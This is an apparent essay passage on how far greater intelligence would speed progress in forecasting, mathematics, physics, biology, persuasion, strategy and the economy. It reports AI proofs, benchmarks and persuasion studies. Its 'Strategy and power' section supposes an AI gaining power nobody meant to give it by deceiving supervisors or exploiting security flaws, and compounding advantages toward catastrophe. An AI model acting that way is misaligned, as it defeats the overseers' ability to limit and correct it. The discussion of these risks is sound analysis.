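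One argument that forecasting is already near its ceiling rests on a study that found prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent in sports and 6 percent for films. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that these figures measure differences in root mean squared error. Suppose one team in every match has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who can't tell which team it is will say 50 percent and have an error of 0.5. A forecaster who always knows will have an error of 0.458, only 8 percent lower, but will pick the winner 70 percent of the time instead of half the time. A small reduction in error can therefore reflect a large difference in skill. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will keep improving.

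Forecasts about AI also seem to have room for improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best forecasters, both people and AI systems, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are a bias that a better forecaster could remove.

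Researchers could also measure the irreducible error in an artificial world. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, mainly to see whether they can predict what would happen if one thing changed. Replaying a saved game hundreds of times from the same point and counting how often each outcome occurs gives a good estimate of the true probability p, which nobody can observe for an election. Researchers could then calculate how much of a forecaster's error is avoidable. But a forecaster close to the limit in Freeciv could still be far from it in the real world.

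Even a proven limit on forecasting might not apply to other kinds of work. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that such a limit would support Narayanan and Kapoor's general view less than Alexander allows. The AI Futures Project considers it more plausible that people are near the maximum in forecasting than in energy generation. An engineer trying to improve a solar cell can build one and measure it, which doesn't require predicting events such as elections.

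## What could such a mind accomplish, field by field?

More intelligence helps with a task only if intelligence is what the task is short of. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows a term from economics to make this point. An air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, so its marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes asking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent mind:

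- The outside world has its own speed. Cells don't divide faster because someone is thinking faster, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data can be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic or too complex to untangle.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the decisions of governments.
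- Physical laws limit such things as the speed of travel and the energy cost of computing.

A mind can't break physical laws, but with time it can often find ways around other limits. For example, an AI that couldn't speed up a study in mice might invent a test on cells that could replace it.

Amodei imagines an AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Some people use "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable. Amodei thinks the effect of the AI he describes would vary by field, falling somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little.

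### Speeding up part of a project

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Two of them go to experiments that nobody can hurry, and eight go to everything else, such as planning, analysis and writing. If AI speeds up everything else, the project takes this long:

| Speed of everything else | Total time | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 2 years and 10 months | 3.6 |
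| 100 times faster | 2 years and 1 month | 4.8 |
| 10,000 times faster | 2 years and 7 hours | 5.0 |
| Instant | 2 years | 5 |

A fifth of the work can't be hurried, so even doing the rest instantly would make the project only five times faster. Speeding up the rest a hundredfold would already make it about 4.8 times faster.

Choosing better experiments could save much more time. Suppose the two years consist of 24 month-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last. A mind that chose experiments well enough to need only six would finish in six months, 20 times as fast as the original project. If the experiments didn't depend on one another, and there was enough equipment, it could run all 24 in the first month. The speedup therefore depends on how many experiments have to happen in sequence, which is hard to know before doing the research.

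### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and proof assistants can check the results, so it has fewer bottlenecks than almost any other field. It is also where AI has made the most progress. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model solved a somewhat famous open problem for the first time exactly six months before the Riemann hypothesis was solved.

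That first problem was the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid of points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, in any arrangement, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot, and the result as the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had written it.

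In July another OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s question about networks, in just under an hour using 64 agents in parallel. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom calls the proof short and elementary, and thinks someone could have found it in the 1980s. He suspects that people tried the obvious version of the key step, saw it fail and moved on, while the AI kept trying small variations. He thinks both conjectures needed patience more than new theory, and that this is probably true of only a small proportion of open problems.

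OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September took much more work. The problem is whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and the proof describes a case in which they do. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the company used 10,000 AI agents. If they all worked for the full 88 hours, the total was 880,000 hours, about what 440 people work in a year.

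The Riemann hypothesis was a better test of Bloom's view, because mathematicians expected a proof to need new ideas. It concerns the prime numbers, which seem to turn up at random. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that as the limit rises, this error never grows much faster than the limit's square root, which for one million is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as a claim that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line.

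Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. It did raise the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Even a proof for 99 percent would have left room for infinitely many exceptions.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. The proof fills 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, according to the same article. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

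Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked together on a simpler problem. He says Claude then supplied many of the ideas that followed and "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together, though Claude evidently contributed more than persistent work. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that an earlier AI proof of a weaker version had mostly combined familiar ideas, but that at first glance he thought the new proof was different.

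Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because wedding plans can't be tested and scored thousands of times the way proofs and programs can.

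Other bottlenecks appear when someone wants to use a theorem. Linear programming is the problem of getting the best result within fixed limits, such as the largest profit a bakery can make with its flour, ovens and staff. In November OpenAI released a method, found by AI, whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, counts finding such a method as one of the two big open problems in optimization. But the result is about the worst cases, and existing software already solves most practical ones quickly, so the new method may not help the bakery.

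Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a result from the same day that could matter more. OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25, compared with n³ for the school method. For n = 10,000, the formulas give a billion steps instead of a trillion. AI systems spend much of their time on such multiplications, so even part of this saving would be valuable. However, the formulas leave out constant factors. If the new method's constant factor were a thousand times larger than the school method's, it would save nothing for tables of that size.

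### Physics

Physics shares much of its mathematics with the results above, but a physical theory also has to describe the world. One result from 2026 lies between mathematics and physics. In October, OpenAI announced an existence proof for certain quantum theories in four dimensions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three 'major' scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. In November, a committee of physicists and mathematicians accepted the proof for Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), adds that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

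Physicists had used theories of this kind for about fifty years without knowing whether they were mathematically sound. The proof shows that this one is, but changes none of its predictions. Mathematicians still want a proof of the "mass gap", which would explain why the theory allows no particles of arbitrarily small energy.

AI is already extremely good at calculation in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. In one, the solver must calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions. This requires finding a published solution to a similar problem in five dimensions, adapting its equations and writing a program to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33. At first it seemed to have made several more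 mistakes, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended answer involved a play on the wording. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, which suggests that it had memorized much of the research literature.

These were deliberately problems that known techniques could solve. Chandra and colleagues point out that such a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something to compute. They found that current agents lack a physicist's taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When they wrote, in October 2026, AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

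A harder test gave much lower scores. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. The AI receives a brief like one a professor might give a new student, and has to review the literature, choose a method, get the right numbers and write a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which had been almost perfect at calculation, passed 23 percent.

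The physicists read all of Astra's attempts from an earlier round. Among the failures, 48 percent involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough, such as checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Another 34 percent involved poor intuition, for example about which source of error in an experiment mattered most. Mistakes in physics itself were less common.

The scores don't show how AI compares with people, because each attempt was limited to ten hours, whereas the physicists had spent an average of about 270 days on the original projects. The grading was also imperfect, and You and colleagues found that it had unfairly failed nine of Astra's attempts. But the gap between these scores and those on the calculation test is large, and it fits the view that the remaining weakness is judgment rather than knowledge.

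A much more intelligent mind might need far less data to find a new theory. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world with an average IQ of 140, where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. When the stars begin to change in brightness, people study the changes as a message. According to LessWrong's summary, the story's point is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. A huge team that examined such a transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

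In the same story, Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He says the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, though perhaps not the leading one. titotal, a computational physicist, calls the claim wrong or at least misleading.

If we look only at the apple's position, any three frames fit some constant acceleration. So if the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 centimeters in three frames taken a tenth of a second apart, the first real test is whether the fourth shows about 45. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple differ by less than one part in a billion, far too little to see in a webcam picture with only about a thousand rows of pixels, so the frames give no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's much simpler theory.

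Yudkowsky could answer that he called the theory only a candidate, and that a picture also contains shadows, textures and perhaps a bent blade of grass. That is fair, but a candidate is of little use if the data can't distinguish it from its rivals. Einstein needed few observations because some of them were very informative. One was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree, which took astronomers many decades of measurements to establish. A superintelligence might need fewer observations than Einstein, but they would have to be ones for which the competing theories predicted different results.

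### Biology and medicine

Biological data are noisy and experiments are slow, but Amodei still forecasts that powerful AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. The possible results he lists include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, ending most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He infers that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries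 could come at least ten times as fast.

The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because biologists worked out what CRISPR does only after sequencing the genes of many bacteria and viruses, so some of the 25 years were spent waiting for data. AlphaFold's success with protein shapes is better evidence, but AlphaFold learned from a large collection of shapes that people had already measured, and few other problems in biology have such good data.

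Parts of the forecast also go beyond a century of normal progress. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A hundred years at that rate would reduce them by 87 percent, whereas the 95 percent reduction he considers possible would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, but mostly because fewer people died young. Doubling it again, to 150, would require most people to live longer than anyone ever has, which he acknowledges is a different kind of problem.

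New treatments then have to pass trials in people, and Amodei blames much of the delay in these trials on drugs that barely work. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a drug raises this to 55 percent. If the drug raises it to 90 percent, about 20 in each group are enough. An AI that designed much better drugs could therefore make trials much smaller.

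Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, researchers must give it to about 30,000 people, however well it works, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one case. Some harms and benefits also take years to appear. A trial of a drug against aging could last for decades unless researchers found a measurement, such as a blood test, that reliably predicted how long people would live.

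In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators didn't authorize it until December. Even a perfect designer would have saved only those few days. Amodei thinks approval could have taken two months instead of nine, but that depends mainly on what risks people will accept and how they run trials. His forecast could still hold if AI can develop many treatments at once, since a year's delay for each would leave time for several rounds of development in a decade.

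### Persuasion

An AI could get around some human constraints by changing people's minds. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 measured how well AI can do this in politics.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 AI models about political issues. In the most persuasive setup, people's agreement with a statement moved by about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by about 26 points among those who had disagreed at first. For one of the models, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

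Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The best instruction was to give as many relevant facts and as much evidence as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Larger models were also more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points.

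*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects in a real presidential campaign. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, which is still several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on polite argument and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

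These results suggest that AI persuades mainly by producing many relevant claims quickly, which takes broad knowledge more than deep insight into the listener. The studies tested models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they don't show the most that AI could do. But they probably overstate AI's effect outside the laboratory, because the participants had agreed to talk, whereas most voters could just close the chat window. No participant had to give up money or act against their own interests, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI can make people do.

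Small effects can still matter in a close election. If a tenth of voters talked with a chatbot and one in 25 of them switched sides, that would be 0.4 percent of all voters, and the margin would change by 0.8 percentage points. Several national elections have been closer than that. The other side could use a chatbot too, so the advantage would go mainly to whoever reached more people.

### Strategy and power

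An AI might not have to be better than us at everything to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that being far better in one or two respects might be enough, and that even small advantages can compound very quickly. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every year while the other doubles them every two years. After ten years, the first group's resources have grown 1,024-fold and the second's 32-fold. The gap grows this large only if the slower group neither copies the faster one nor stops it, so much depends on how soon people notice.

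Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument confuses intelligence with power, which their Knight First Amendment Institute paper defines as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people owe most of their power to technology rather than to better brains, so AI can make people more powerful too. On this view, the power people let AI systems have is what matters, and a system could be very intelligent without controlling anything important, just as Stockfish has no influence over anything but chess.

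The distinction is useful because people can limit an AI's access to money, machines and other computers without making it less intelligent. These limits offer less protection if the system can gain power that nobody meant to give it, such as by earning money, deceiving its supervisors or finding flaws in their security. Companies also have a strong incentive to give their AI systems more access, since a system that can act is worth more than one that can only advise. The disagreement is largely about whether people would keep the limits in place and whether they would work.

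In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to affect jobs slowly because companies have to build products, reorganize work and deal with regulation, but that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of this. They therefore want society to become more resilient through many separate defenses, instead of depending on keeping powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. Defenders can use AI too, but hospitals and water companies, for example, may adopt it as slowly as other organizations.

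People can expect great benefits from AI and still take these dangers seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about the same level of AI that he expects to transform medicine, and he repeats his earlier definition of it word for word.

### The economy

Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion in the summer of 2026 that machines more intelligent than people had arrived, but everyday life had changed little. Most people still commuted, sat in front of a computer and collected a paycheck. Productivity was growing fairly well but not amazingly, and slightly more people drove long-distance trucks than a decade earlier. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom he quotes, blames governance and other frictions for the slow change. Others, including Chollet, suspect diminishing returns to intelligence.

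It is too early to tell these explanations apart, because we would expect a slow start whether AI's eventual effect is large or small. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories made large gains from electricity only in the 1920s, after many owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

Smith thinks AI could greatly raise productivity even if it never became much more intelligent than a person, and he gives three ways this might happen. First, people can add more AI by paying for chips and data centers, whereas the number of human minds depends on births. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. The computer also doesn't have to fit inside the machine it controls, so a data center the size of a football field could direct a robot the size of an ant.

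How much this is worth depends on what else production needs. If thinking makes up 40 percent of the cost of a product and becomes free, the product costs 60 percent as much, and the same money buys 1.67 times as much of it. To increase output further, AI has to make the physical work cheaper too, which means building robots, factories and power stations. Smith expects something like another industrial revolution, not unlimited growth.

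His second way is to collect know-how that no single worker has, like the many small tricks behind Zeiss's mirrors. Chinese companies have spent four decades learning to separate rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, cheaply and at scale. An American refinery could record everything its workers and machines do, and an AI could use the recordings to suggest small improvements. If that let companies improve their processes five times as fast, the whole economy would speed up. But the refinery would still have to try each change on real ore, and many would fail.

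The third way is through the "cloud laws" that people may be unable to grasp. Chollet expects groups of people with good tools to match most of what AI can do. Smith replies that people can work together only on patterns they can explain to one another, while an AI can use a pattern without simplifying it first. He suggests that plasma might follow such laws. If it does, an AI that knew them could keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable without anyone understanding how, but engineers would have to rely on tests to find out when its methods fail.
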